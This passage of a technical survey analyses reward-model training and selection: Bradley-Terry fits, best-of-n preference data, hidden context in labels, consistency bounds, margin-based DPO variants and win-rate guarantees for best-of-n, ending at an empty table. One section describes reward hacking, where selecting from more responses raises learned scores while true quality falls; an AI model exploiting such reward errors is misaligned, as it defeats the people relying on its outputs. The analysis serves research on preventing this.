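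Strong stochastic transitivity protects against such reversals only if the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Suppose four responses have the majority order A, B, C, D. Labellers prefer A to B 55% of the time. They prefer A to C, B to C and C to D 60% of the time, and they prefer both A and B to D 95% of the time. This satisfies the condition, so independent sampling would recover the order. But suppose the dataset contains only the pairs A–C, C–D and B–D. Three gaps can fit three pairs exactly:

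- A is 0.41 above C.
- C is 0.41 above D.
- B is 2.94 above D.

The fit scores B at 2.94 and A at 0.81, relative to D. A does at least as well as B against each of the other two responses and beats B directly, yet its score is more than two points lower. The logistic regret on the sampled pairs is zero, so a held-out test set drawn in the same way would not reveal the error. Adding a few comparisons of the missing pairs wouldn't correct this, because their weight in the loss would be too small.

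Developers create uneven pairings whenever they choose which responses to compare, for instance by pairing outputs of particular models or picking responses of similar quality. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best available policy and that of the policy RLHF produces, for a population of users with different utilities. Under a limit on KL divergence, this ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply users' choices respond to utility, even when the two responses are drawn independently. When the draws are correlated, no bound in terms of that sharpness exists. These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they are weak evidence about a typical dataset, but they show that correlated pairs are the more dangerous design.

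### Training on the best of several responses

A common way to choose pairs is to draw n responses, label the best as chosen, and label either the worst or a random one of the others as rejected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which rewards these datasets induce, assuming that the labels follow a true reward without error.

Their analysis starts from a simplified version in which the rejected response is drawn independently of the chosen one. If a(y) is the probability that y appears as the chosen response and b(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one, the odds that y is the chosen member of the pair y, z are a(y)b(z) to a(z)b(y). These are the Bradley-Terry odds when each response y has the score log(a(y)/b(y)). The Bradley-Terry model therefore holds because of how the dataset was built, whether or not it describes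 how people choose.

When no single response has much probability, the learned scores have a simple form in terms of F, the share of the base distribution that is worse than y. The table gives these scores up to a constant, along with two gaps for n = 4.

| Source of the rejected response | Learned score | Gap between 50th and 90th percentile | Gap between 10th and 50th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
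| A separate draw from the base distribution | (n − 1) log F | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| The worst of n separate draws | (n − 1) log(F/(1 − F)) | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Both scores preserve the true order, but the gaps between scores depend on n and the responses' ranks, not on how much better one response is than another. Using separate random draws compresses differences among good responses relative to those among bad ones. Reinforcement learning on these scores would then optimise a reward whose scale depends partly on the choice of n.

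In real datasets the chosen and rejected responses come from the same n candidates, so the chosen one is always better. The same response therefore wins every time a pair appears, and an unrestricted reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps between scores. The size of the gaps then depends on whatever limits the scores. For a convex class of bounded reward functions, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned gaps approach those of the simplified version as n grows. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(n − 1) for random rejection and exponentially for worst-response rejection.

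A larger n has opposing effects on how much data training needs. It widens the gaps, which makes them easier to learn, but it also concentrates the comparisons on extreme responses and leaves the middle of the range poorly connected. In a synthetic experiment with at least 8,192 comparisons, n = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and with 131,072 comparisons it beat n = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On real prompts, with an existing reward model supplying the labels, larger n helped when comparisons were few. Training on 2,048 comparisons with n = 16 matched training on 8,192 with n = 2. Smaller values of n caught up with larger ones as the data grew but did not overtake them. The authors suggest that connectivity mattered less here because their test pairs weren't spread evenly over the range of responses.

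### Win rate and average benefit

A high win rate doesn't imply a high average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they followed. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If reading about it costs 80% of users 1 unit of benefit and gives the other 20% a gain of 20 units, the average benefit is 3.2 units. But the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it lower.

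A similar problem arises when outcomes vary by chance. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, compares two policies. One scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, and the other always scores 0.85. The steady policy has the higher average score, but the variable one wins 70% of their comparisons. A Bradley-Terry ranking therefore puts the variable policy first, and more data only increases confidence in that ranking.

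Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that the learned order matches average utility if the hidden context acts as independent noise with the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Neither the chatbot example nor the robot example meets these conditions. They also construct a case where the fit orders some pair wrongly even though the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. A better loss would not solve the problem in general. They show that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because populations with different averages can produce identical comparisons.

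They also tested a case where the hidden context is the labelling instruction. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to defeat safety training.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
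|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that does worse on each criterion than the model trained for that criterion. When the researchers had a model predict a distribution of scores for each response and used a low quantile of that distribution as the score, the rate of harmful preferences fell to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. These figures describe the reward models' choices, and the study did not train policies on those models.

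If a single score can't represent the disagreement, a developer can use several. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a weighted set of reward functions in which the total weight of the functions that prefer y to z matches the share of people who do. In the A, B, C example, three functions with weights of 50%, 5% and 45% would match exactly. They prove that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough for a mean squared error of ε, but that finding a perfect set is NP-hard in general. A separate policy is then trained on each function, so someone still has to decide which policy answers which user.

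### Training a classifier instead

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. They call this property order consistency and prove a guarantee for it, assuming that labels are more likely to be correct when the true rewards are further apart. If the model disagrees with a share e of the labels, the most favourable choice of the guarantee's free parameters gives a probability of correct order of at least 1 − 4√e, minus the share of pairs whose labels are too unreliable. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once the model disagrees with one label in sixteen, and human preference data are usually much noisier than that.

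The win-rate argument supports a stronger conclusion under the same assumption. If a label's reliability depends only on the true difference in reward and increases with it, strong stochastic transitivity holds. With independent sampling, unrestricted scores and enough data, the Bradley-Terry fit then recovers the true order however noisy the labels are, as long as they carry some information.

As an alternative to the Bradley-Terry model, they propose splitting up the pairs. Each winner becomes a positive example and each loser a negative one, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict whether a response won, given only that response and its prompt. The score is the log odds the classifier assigns to winning. An accurate classifier predicts the share of a response's comparisons that it wins, so under independent sampling it also ranks responses by win rate. For A, B and C, it would learn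 scores of 0.20, 0.85 and −1.10. These give the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit, but the gaps between them are wider and don't estimate the log odds of any pair.

Treating items one at a time has a theoretical precedent. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) studies the task of ranking relevant items above irrelevant ones. Separate losses for each item are consistent for this task, while nonlinear convex losses on pairs are not. Preference data differ because each label compares two responses, so a response's chance of winning depends on the other response.

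This makes the classifier more vulnerable to uneven pairing. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, with true scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. A is compared only with B and wins 73% of the time. B is compared with C nine times as often as with A, and wins 82% of its comparisons overall. The classifier puts B above A because B faced weaker opponents. The Bradley-Terry fit accounts for the opponents' strength and recovers all the gaps between scores. Sun and his co-authors tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and two datasets, and present the classifier as a flexible alternative that works with any off-the-shelf method. That convenience is its main attraction, and it is safest when a developer draws both responses at random from the same policy.

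## When the model class is limited

The win-rate results assumed that training can give any response any score. Training a real network can return only some scoring functions, which form its model class, written H.

### Consistency within a class

So far, regret has compared a model with the best conceivable one. For a restricted class, the natural comparison is with the best member of H. A surrogate is H-consistent if driving its loss down to the lowest value attainable in H also drives the target loss down to its lowest value in H. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Estimation Error of Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, introduced a version with rates, now called an H-consistency bound:

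target excess + target gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + surrogate gap)

Both excesses are relative to the best member of H, and Γ is non-decreasing. The bound is useful if Γ approaches zero as its argument does.

The two gaps are minimizability gaps, each defined as the lowest average loss that a single member of H can reach, minus the lowest average loss possible if each pair could have its own member. The earlier example with responses A, B and C has such a gap even though its scores are unrestricted. The best single set of scores has an average logistic loss of 0.595. Fitting each pair separately would lower this to 0.525, so the gap is 0.070. Even after perfect training, the bound only guarantees a misranking regret below 0.37, while the actual regret is 0.033. The gap depends only on the class and the data, so more training cannot shrink it.

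*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the minimizability gap is zero for the class of all measurable functions when the loss depends on one input at a time. Mohri and Zhong extend this claim to scores on pairs, but A, B and C are a counterexample. They do prove that the logistic loss on pairs has no minimizability gap if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true reward belongs to H.

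### A class with no useful guarantee

Mohri and Zhong's Theorem 4.3 describes classes for which the guarantee fails even when both gaps are zero. It has three premises about H:

- For any pair and either label, some model in H orders the pair as labelled.
- H contains the zero function, which scores every response 0.
- However small a number ε is, there is some pair of different responses whose score gap stays below ε under every model in H. (The paper's name for this is equicontinuity, though the usual definition is stronger.)

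The theorem states that if Γ is continuous at zero and the bound holds for every model in H and every distribution of pairs, then Γ is at least 1 everywhere. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. The theorem extends a result proved for general pairwise ranking in *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023).

Suppose the data contain only one pair of responses, y and y', every labeller prefers y', and no model in H can separate the two by more than 0.01. Both minimizability gaps are then zero. Some model orders the pair correctly, so the lowest error in H is 0. The lowest logistic loss in H is at least log(1 + e^(−0.01)) = 0.688. The zero function has a loss of log 2 = 0.693, only about 0.005 more, but it ties the two responses. The paper counts a tie as a prediction of y, so the zero function's error is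 1, and Γ(0.005) must be at least 1. By the third premise, there is another pair with a limit of 0.001, which gives Γ(0.0005) ≥ 1. Repeating the argument with smaller limits gives Γ ≥ 1 at values arbitrarily close to zero.

For an unrestricted model class, a wrong order on a unanimous pair has an excess loss of at least 0.693. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) derives the calibration function for linear classifiers whose limited bias term caps the score they can give some inputs. The formula gives the smallest possible excess loss for a wrong order when it is applied to score gaps and converted to natural logarithms.

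| Largest possible gap | Labellers split 70/30 | Labellers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.082 | 0.380 |
| No limit | 0.082 | 0.693 |

When the limit B is small, the misranking regret can be roughly 2/B times the logistic excess, or 200 times at B = 0.01. Theorem 4.3 covers classes that have pairs with B arbitrarily close to zero.

### Requiring a margin

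Mohri and Zhong address this by requiring a minimum score gap, the margin γ. In the strict version, H contains only models that separate every pair by at least γ. Any model that misranks a pair then does so by at least γ, and the misranking excess is at most the logistic excess divided by γ (with the minimizability gaps added to each side). But if scores vary continuously with the prompt, they cannot rank y higher on some prompts and y' higher on others without tying somewhere in between, which the margin forbids. The strict version therefore suits only discontinuous models, or preferences that never change with the prompt.

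The practical version puts the margin in the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2. If z is the winner's lead, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(γ − z)). A misordered pair has a loss of at least log(1 + e^γ), which gives a simple inequality for any class:

share of labels the model gets wrong ≤ average loss / log(1 + e^γ)

Mohri and Zhong turn this into a bound on excess error by adding a term for margins that the class cannot reach. In the example with a limit of 0.01, if γ = 1, the excess loss contributes 0.006 and the added term contributes 0.994. The total is 1, so the margin doesn't make the guarantee useful for this pair.

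The inequality also holds at γ = 0, which is the ordinary logistic loss, so an average loss of 0.07 limits the error to 10% for any model class. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that minimising the surrogate to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. The loss in the counterexample is near the class's minimum of 0.688, not near zero. The inequality is little help with noisy labels. At a loss of 0.45, the floor estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labels, it limits the error only to 65%.

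A larger margin improves the denominator, but the model may not be able to satisfy it. If no gap can exceed K, the guarantee cannot fall below the loss at K divided by the loss at a tie, both computed with the margin. Mohri and Zhong call this ratio the margin-capacity profile and use it to rank losses by their tails, meaning how fast the loss grows as a pair gets further into the wrong order. The table gives the ratio for K = 1. Its hinge losses are max(0, 1 − z) raised to the second or third power, before the shift by γ.

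| Loss | Growth in the tail | Ratio at γ = 2 | Ratio at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Linear | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Squared hinge | Quadratic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Cubic hinge | Cubic | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The cubic hinge has the best guarantee, but at γ = 2 it still allows 30% error on data that the class could order perfectly. All three ratios approach 1 as the margin grows. The comparison also assumes noiseless labels. The cubic hinge, like the exponential loss, is sensitive to careless labels. Its loss is 216 when a labeller picks the response that scores 5 points lower. Adding a margin to the exponential loss has no effect, because it multiplies every loss by the same constant.

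Another drawback of a uniform margin is that it requires a gap even between the scores of two paraphrases of the same answer. Mohri and Zhong therefore scale the margin by the semantic distance between the responses, measured with text embeddings. They apply this to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Their method, SA-DPO, subtracts the scaled margin from the preferred response's lead in score. Their theorem for scaled margins also divides each pair's loss by its value when the two scores are equal, but the SA-DPO objective omits this weighting. The margin also shrinks towards zero for similar responses, where they say a margin is necessary.

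*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives a different reason to add a margin to DPO. DPO's loss depends on how much more strongly the trained policy prefers the winner than the reference policy does. If the reference policy strongly favours the loser, the trained policy can reach a low loss while still giving the loser more probability than the winner.

### The experiments

Mohri and Zhong first trained Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of near-synonyms. Over five runs, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 with a score gap of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 with a gap of about 6.3. They attribute DPO's result to the difficulty of enforcing a margin on identical responses, but standard DPO has no margin. SA-DPO targets a wider gap than DPO on every pair, and it produced one almost four times as wide, so the test is not evidence that relaxing the margin helps. A fixed-margin method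 would have been the right comparison.

The second test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, a margin of 1 and a fine-tuning method that restricts how much the model can change. Final ranking accuracy followed the predicted order, with 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured only 72.6% accuracy on the dataset's helpfulness comparisons for a reward model trained on those labels. The 99.7% probably reflects memorised training labels, including the mistaken ones.

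The more informative results come from two ordinary preference datasets, on which Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and SimPO. SimPO uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. They set the average margin to about 0.7 for both SA-DPO and SimPO, and split the test pairs at the median semantic distance.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
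| UltraFeedback, similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, distinct half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The gains are consistent, but most are small. SimPO also drops the reference policy, so the difference between its results and SA-DPO's doesn't isolate the effect of scaling the margin.

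In a comparison of generated text on 200 prompts, PairRM, a model that compares two responses side by side, also ranked SA-DPO's response above DPO's 58.5% of the time. Accounting only for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 65%. The comparison did not include SimPO, so the improvement could come from having any margin at all.

### How much the premises matter

The third premise, that some pairs always have tiny gaps, depends on the scale of the scores. In a standard reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's final-layer representation, so the gap between two responses is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between their representations. Responses with nearly the same representation therefore have nearly the same score if the weights have a fixed limit. Without that limit, any model that separates a pair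 can be scaled up until the gap is as large as desired, and the premise fails for every pair.

Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy the premise because they are continuous, but later argue that these models can meet any margin because their outputs are unbounded. The same class cannot do both. The premise requires a common limit on how steeply scores can change across all networks in the class, which the continuity of each network does not guarantee. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows that linear models with bounded weights and networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant (a cap on steepness) have such a limit. Even then, text of bounded length forms only finitely many pairs, so the smallest limit on a score gap is above zero and the guarantee still holds, though very loosely. Real training falls somewhere between the limited and unlimited cases, since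 weight decay and a finite number of steps keep scores from growing indefinitely. DPO's gap of 1.7 on near-synonyms suggests that the limits in practice are far above 0.01.

The tie convention matters much less. Counting a tie as half an error would lower the bound in the proof above from 1 to ½, but a small change to the proof restores it to 1. In the changed proof, every labeller prefers y, and a model that scores y' above y by at most 0.01 replaces the zero function. This model's excess loss is at most 0.01, and its error is 1 under any tie convention.

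The worst-case distribution matters more. The theorem requires one bound to cover every distribution, including one made up entirely of the hardest pair. If such pairs are 5% of a dataset, misordering all of them lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. In an image-ranking experiment in *Ranking with Abstention*, the network misordered 8.3% of pairs overall. The losses that Mao and colleagues report when the system may decline to rank close pairs imply an error of about 11% on the closest 7% of pairs and 8% on the rest. The network did worse on close pairs but was far from misordering all of them.

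If two synonymous responses have almost equal true rewards, choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing, and labellers should split almost evenly between them. Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds, the true reward belongs to H, and no model in H can separate a pair by more than 0.01. Then at most 50.25% of labellers can prefer either response, so a wrong order adds only 0.005 to the misranking regret. Under these assumptions, the square-root guarantee for unrestricted models applies again. The counterexample combines unanimous labels with a tiny gap in model scores, so people see a clear difference that no model in the class can represent.

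A reward model may give a correct program and a copy with one logical error nearly identical representations. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Bradley-Terry loss tends to give such pairs weak training updates. For the final layer's weights, the size of the update equals the prediction error times the distance between the two representations, so a close pair has little influence even when the model orders it wrongly. The paper's method, NormBT, weights each pair by the inverse of this distance. It improved accuracy by more than 5% on the reasoning category of RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark with many such pairs.

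NormBT gives close pairs more weight, while SA-DPO requires a smaller gap on them. A developer could do both, but a margin based on semantic distance cannot distinguish a harmless paraphrase from a decisive error. Mohri and Zhong also suggest a margin proportional to the score difference under a trusted reward model. This would require a wide gap on the faulty program and a narrow one on the paraphrase, provided the trusted model can distinguish them.

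## Choosing the best of n responses

Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 1% of the reference policy's responses and orders everything else correctly. It misorders a pair only when exactly one of the two responses comes from that 1%, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. But best-of-n returns one of these bad responses whenever the n samples include one, which happens 15% of the time at n = 16 and 92% at n = 256.

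A second reward model orders the better half of responses perfectly and ranks them all above the worse half, which it orders at random. A quarter of all pairs lie within the worse half, and the model gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is 87.5%. Best-of-n with this model returns the best candidate unless every candidate comes from the worse half. At n = 16, the probability of that is 1 in 65,536.

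The second model misorders six times as many pairs as the first but is far better for selection. Its win rate against the reference policy, judged by the true reward, is 94% at n = 16 and 99.6% at n = 256. The first model's win rate peaks at 82% when n is 9 or 10, then falls to 50%, no better than a single random draw, near n = 68 and to 8% at n = 256. When choosing from more responses keeps raising the score but lowers the true quality, researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation.

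### Why errors grow at most n-fold

Pairwise error measures mistakes on typical responses, but best-of-n returns unusual ones. The two are connected because best-of-n can only return a response it has drawn. The chance that y appears among n draws is at most n·π_ref(y), so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as the reference policy does, whatever the scores are. If there are no ties, a response that outscores a share u of the reference policy's responses becomes n·u^(n − 1) times as likely. At n = 16, this factor reaches the limit of 16 at the very top and is about 0.0005 at the median.

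Now let m(y) be the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about how y compares with a random response from π_ref. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, m(y) is the pairwise error, written δ here. Since m(y) is never negative, its average over best-of-n's responses is at most nδ. The win rate that the scores predict therefore differs from the true win rate by at most nδ. Without ties, the predicted win rate is n/(n + 1), the expected rank of the highest of n draws, which gives

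true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nδ

Each extra draw adds less to the first term than the one before, while the second term always subtracts another δ. The guaranteed win rate is highest at n = 1/√δ − 1, where it equals (1 − √δ)². With a pairwise error of 0.01, that means nine draws and a win rate of at least 81%.

For the first reward model above, the best guarantee is 74%, at n = 6. For the second, the guarantee never exceeds 42%, because the bound depends only on how many pairs a model misorders, not on where they are. A developer who knew only the second model's accuracy couldn't rule out that choosing responses with it was worse than drawing one at random.

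### The win-rate guarantee and its limit

Sriraman and Block use this argument to compare best-of-n with any other policy π*, the comparator. How well best-of-n does against π* depends on coverage, which they measure by the excess mass E_M, the total amount by which π*'s probabilities exceed M times those of π_ref. If π* draws at random from the best 1% of π_ref's responses, each of them is 100 times as likely as under π_ref. The excess mass is then zero for M of at least 100 and one half for M = 50.

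Their proof has four steps, each of which costs some win rate:

1. Replace π* with the closest policy that makes no response more than M times as likely as π_ref does. This costs at most E_M.
2. Judge that capped policy by the learned scores instead of the true reward. By the argument above, with M in place of n, this costs at most Mδ.
3. Imitate the capped policy using only n draws from π_ref, by accepting each draw with a probability proportional to how strongly the capped policy favours it. The chance of accepting nothing is at most e^(−n/M), and the cost is at most half of that. Best-of-n, given the same draws, returns a response that scores at least as high.
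4. Judge best-of-n's response by the true reward again, which costs at most nδ.

Adding these up gives

win-rate regret ≤ E_M + (M + n)δ + ½e^(−n/M)

for any M. Their Theorem 3 sets M = n/log(1/δ), which reduces the last term to δ/2. (The theorem also multiplies nδ by log(1/δ), but the proof doesn't need this factor.)

Theorem 4 shows that no other way of choosing among the draws can do much better in the worst case. For any selection method, there is a problem on which its regret is at least one sixth of the smallest value of Mδ + E_M. In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score, while the true reward is 1 on a small hidden set and 0 elsewhere. Nearly all pairs are ties under both, so the pairwise error is small. Because the scores carry no information about the hidden set, there is always a possible hidden set whose responses the selection method rarely returns, and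 the proof uses a comparator that favours those responses.

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, and in this sense it is optimal for win rate. The limit is for the worst-case problem with a given pairwise error and coverage. On a particular problem, such as the one with the second reward model above, best-of-n can do much better.

Coverage also determines how many draws are needed. Sriraman and Block consider a perfect reward model and a comparator that always answers from the best 1/M of responses, which are the only ones with value. If all n draws miss those responses, the loss is half a win. This happens with probability (1 − 1/M)^n, so the regret is ½(1 − 1/M)^n. For M = 100, getting the regret below 0.01 takes 390 draws.

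Developers often measure win rate against a stronger model instead of the reference policy. The guarantee still holds if the stronger model makes no response more than L times as likely as π_ref does, but the error term grows from nδ to Lnδ. If the stronger model often writes responses that the reference policy almost never produces, L is so large that the guarantee is vacuous.

### Drawing from the top fraction

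In best-of-n, n controls both how widely to search and how much to trust the highest scores. Sriraman and Block control these separately by adding a second number, M. Their rule draws n responses, keeps the n/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. When n is large, the rule makes no response more than about M times as likely as in a single draw, and increasing n further doesn't raise this limit. They derive the rule as the exact solution to maximising the expected score minus a penalty on excess mass.

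Theorem 5 bounds the regret by a constant times E_M + Mδ + 1/n, so extra draws no longer weaken the guarantee. As n grows, the win rate is at least 1 − 1/(2M) − Mδ. With a pairwise error of 0.01 and M = 7, this lower bound is 86%, compared with 81% for best-of-n.

The table shows win rates for the two reward models from the start of the section.

| Selection rule | Worst 1% scored highest | Worse half in random order |
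|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 80% | 94% |
| Best of 256 | 8% | 99.6% |
| Random choice from the top tenth of 256 | 86% | 95% |

The rule prevents poor results with the first model but lowers the second's performance by about 5 percentage points, because it is designed to pass over the highest-scoring response most of the time. It also needs a good choice of M, and a developer who can tune M could usually tune n instead. Sriraman and Block therefore expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method unless someone needs performance that doesn't decline as n grows. Their paper is theoretical, so how the rule performs on real reward models is an open question.

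### From the training loss to the selected response

The calibration function of the logistic loss turns the logistic regret into a bound on δ, the share of misordered pairs in these guarantees. If at least 75% of labellers agree on every pair, δ is at most the logistic regret divided by 0.131. A logistic regret of 0.0005 nats therefore limits δ to about 0.004. At n = 16, the error term nδ is then at most about 0.06, which guarantees a win rate of at least 88%. At n = 256, the error term can reach 0.98, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

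Even the first of these results depends on a regret of 0.0005, which is about a thousandth of the minimum loss estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers and too small a difference for developers to detect. It also depends on the assumptions that pairs are independent draws from π_ref and that the majority of labellers always prefers the truly better response. Real preference data probably don't meet the 75% condition. If the labellers' splits are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the same logistic regret allows 14% of pairs to be in the wrong order, and the guaranteed win rate is below 50% for every n.

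Those mistakes would all be on close pairs, though, and the win rate used so far counts a narrow win as a full one. A developer could instead count each comparison by the share of labellers who would prefer the selected response. On any pair, the squared difference between the true preference probability and the reward model's estimate is at most half the excess logistic loss (Pinsker's inequality). Its average grows at most n-fold under best-of-n, and an average difference is never larger than the square root of the average squared difference. So best-of-n's win rate among labellers differs from the one the reward model predicts by at most

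√(n × logistic regret / 2)

This bound holds however clear the preferences are, and it grows with √n instead of n. At a logistic regret of 0.0005, it is 0.06 at n = 16 and 0.25 at n = 256.

If preferences don't follow a single true reward, the scores can still rank responses by average win rate, as the Bradley-Terry fit does under independent sampling. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids single scores. Its method, Best-of-Nash, draws n responses and estimates the preference probability for each pair. It then computes a minimax solution, which is a lottery over the candidates that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery gives each response a one-third chance. The method's distance from equilibrium is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the product of the preference model's error and a coverage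 coefficient.

### When the size of a mistake counts

Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, with a true reward of −1,000, while all others have rewards between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the harmful responses highest and is otherwise perfect, its pairwise error is 0.2%. Best-of-16 returns a harmful response 1.6% of the time, which barely affects the win rate but lowers the expected reward by about 16. Changing the −1,000 to −1,000,000 would leave every pairwise comparison the same but make the drop in expected reward about a thousand times larger.

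Sriraman and Block prove that pairwise error and excess mass alone cannot bound expected-reward regret. Their proof lets rewards grow without limit, but the problem can also occur when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the best 0.5% of responses have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward near 0. A reward model orders all responses correctly except the top 1%, which it orders at random, so it misorders only one pair in 20,000. But with many draws, best-of-n returns a nearly worthless response half the time, and no other use of these scores could do better. The win rate is still above 99%, because even the nearly worthless responses it returns are in the top 1%.

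Bounding expected reward requires a measure of how large the score's errors are. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use ε, the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true reward on responses from π_ref. A small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small ε, or the reverse. If the pairwise error is zero, doubling every score keeps it at zero but can make ε large. Even when ε is small, errors in the score can scramble the order of responses whose true rewards are almost equal.

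They measure coverage by a coefficient C, the average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from the comparator. C is 1 if the two policies are the same, and 100 if the comparator draws at random from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses. They prove that, in the worst case, every selection method has a regret of at least ¼ε√C.

Best-of-n falls short of this. Its average squared error is at most nε², by the n-fold argument, so its scores overstate the true reward by at most ε√n on average. Drawing too few responses has a separate cost of about C/n. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

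expected-reward regret ≤ C/n + ε√n

The two terms are equal at n = (C/ε)^(2/3), where the regret is of order C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, this gives 54 draws and a bound of about 0.15, compared with a theoretical limit of ε√C = 0.02. If the reward model's error ε falls to an eighth of its value, the best-of-n bound falls only to a quarter, while the theoretical limit falls to an eighth.

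A better proof would not close this gap, because Theorem 3.2 shows that for every n there is a problem with modest C on which best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Raising n makes the sample more likely to include a good response, but it also makes best-of-n more likely to select a poor one that the reward model scores too highly.

The gap closes under a stronger form of coverage, which limits the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) instead of its average. If that maximum is C_∞, the regret from too few draws falls as e^(−n/C_∞). Setting n to about C_∞·log(1/ε) then brings the total regret to order ε√C_∞, up to a logarithmic factor. But C_∞ can be exponentially large even when C is small, because the comparator may give much more probability than π_ref to a few responses that hardly affect the average.

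Pairwise training can also bound ε, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that both the scores and the true rewards span a range of at most R. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't affect best-of-n, so it can be ignored. By a second-order expansion of the logistic loss, ε² is at most the logistic regret divided by σ(R)(1 − σ(R)). With a regret of 0.0005 and R = 5, ε is at most 0.27, so best-of-16 overstates the true reward by at most 1.1 points out of 5. With R = 10, the bound on ε rises to 3.3, which is too large to guarantee anything about best-of-16. The divisor shrinks exponentially with R because a response that wins 99.9% of the time gets almost the same labels as one that wins 99.99% of the time.

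### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues reach the theoretical limit with a method they call inference-time pessimism, which trusts high scores less when the responses are rare. It aims to return each response with probability

π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where β controls the caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy maximises the expected score minus β times a χ² divergence, a penalty that grows with the square of how far the policy's probabilities depart from the reference policy's.

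The algorithm draws n responses and computes λ from their scores. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with a probability proportional to (r(y) − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative, and returns the first one it accepts. For example, suppose four equally likely responses have scores of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.7, and the last two responses get probabilities of 25% and 75%.

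The weight grows linearly with the score, which limits the effect of an inflated score. Suppose a faulty response has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 1, while every other response scores 0.5. With β = 0.05, pessimism returns the faulty response 1.1% of the time. A KL penalty with the same β makes the weight grow exponentially, so the resulting policy would return it 96% of the time. The two penalties are on different scales, however, so equal values of β don't make them equally conservative. Best-of-1,000 would return the faulty response 63% of the time.

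Theorem 4.1 bounds the regret by a constant times ε√C + βC + ε²/β. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, so the bound is of order ε√C, and more draws don't weaken it. The method needs on the order of √C/ε draws, slightly more than the best n for best-of-n when ε is small. It also needs a good value of β, but the best one depends on ε and C, which a developer doesn't know.

The authors tested both methods on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. They drew about 20,000 responses per problem and repeatedly sampled from these. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy when n is 8,192.

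| Reference policy | Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
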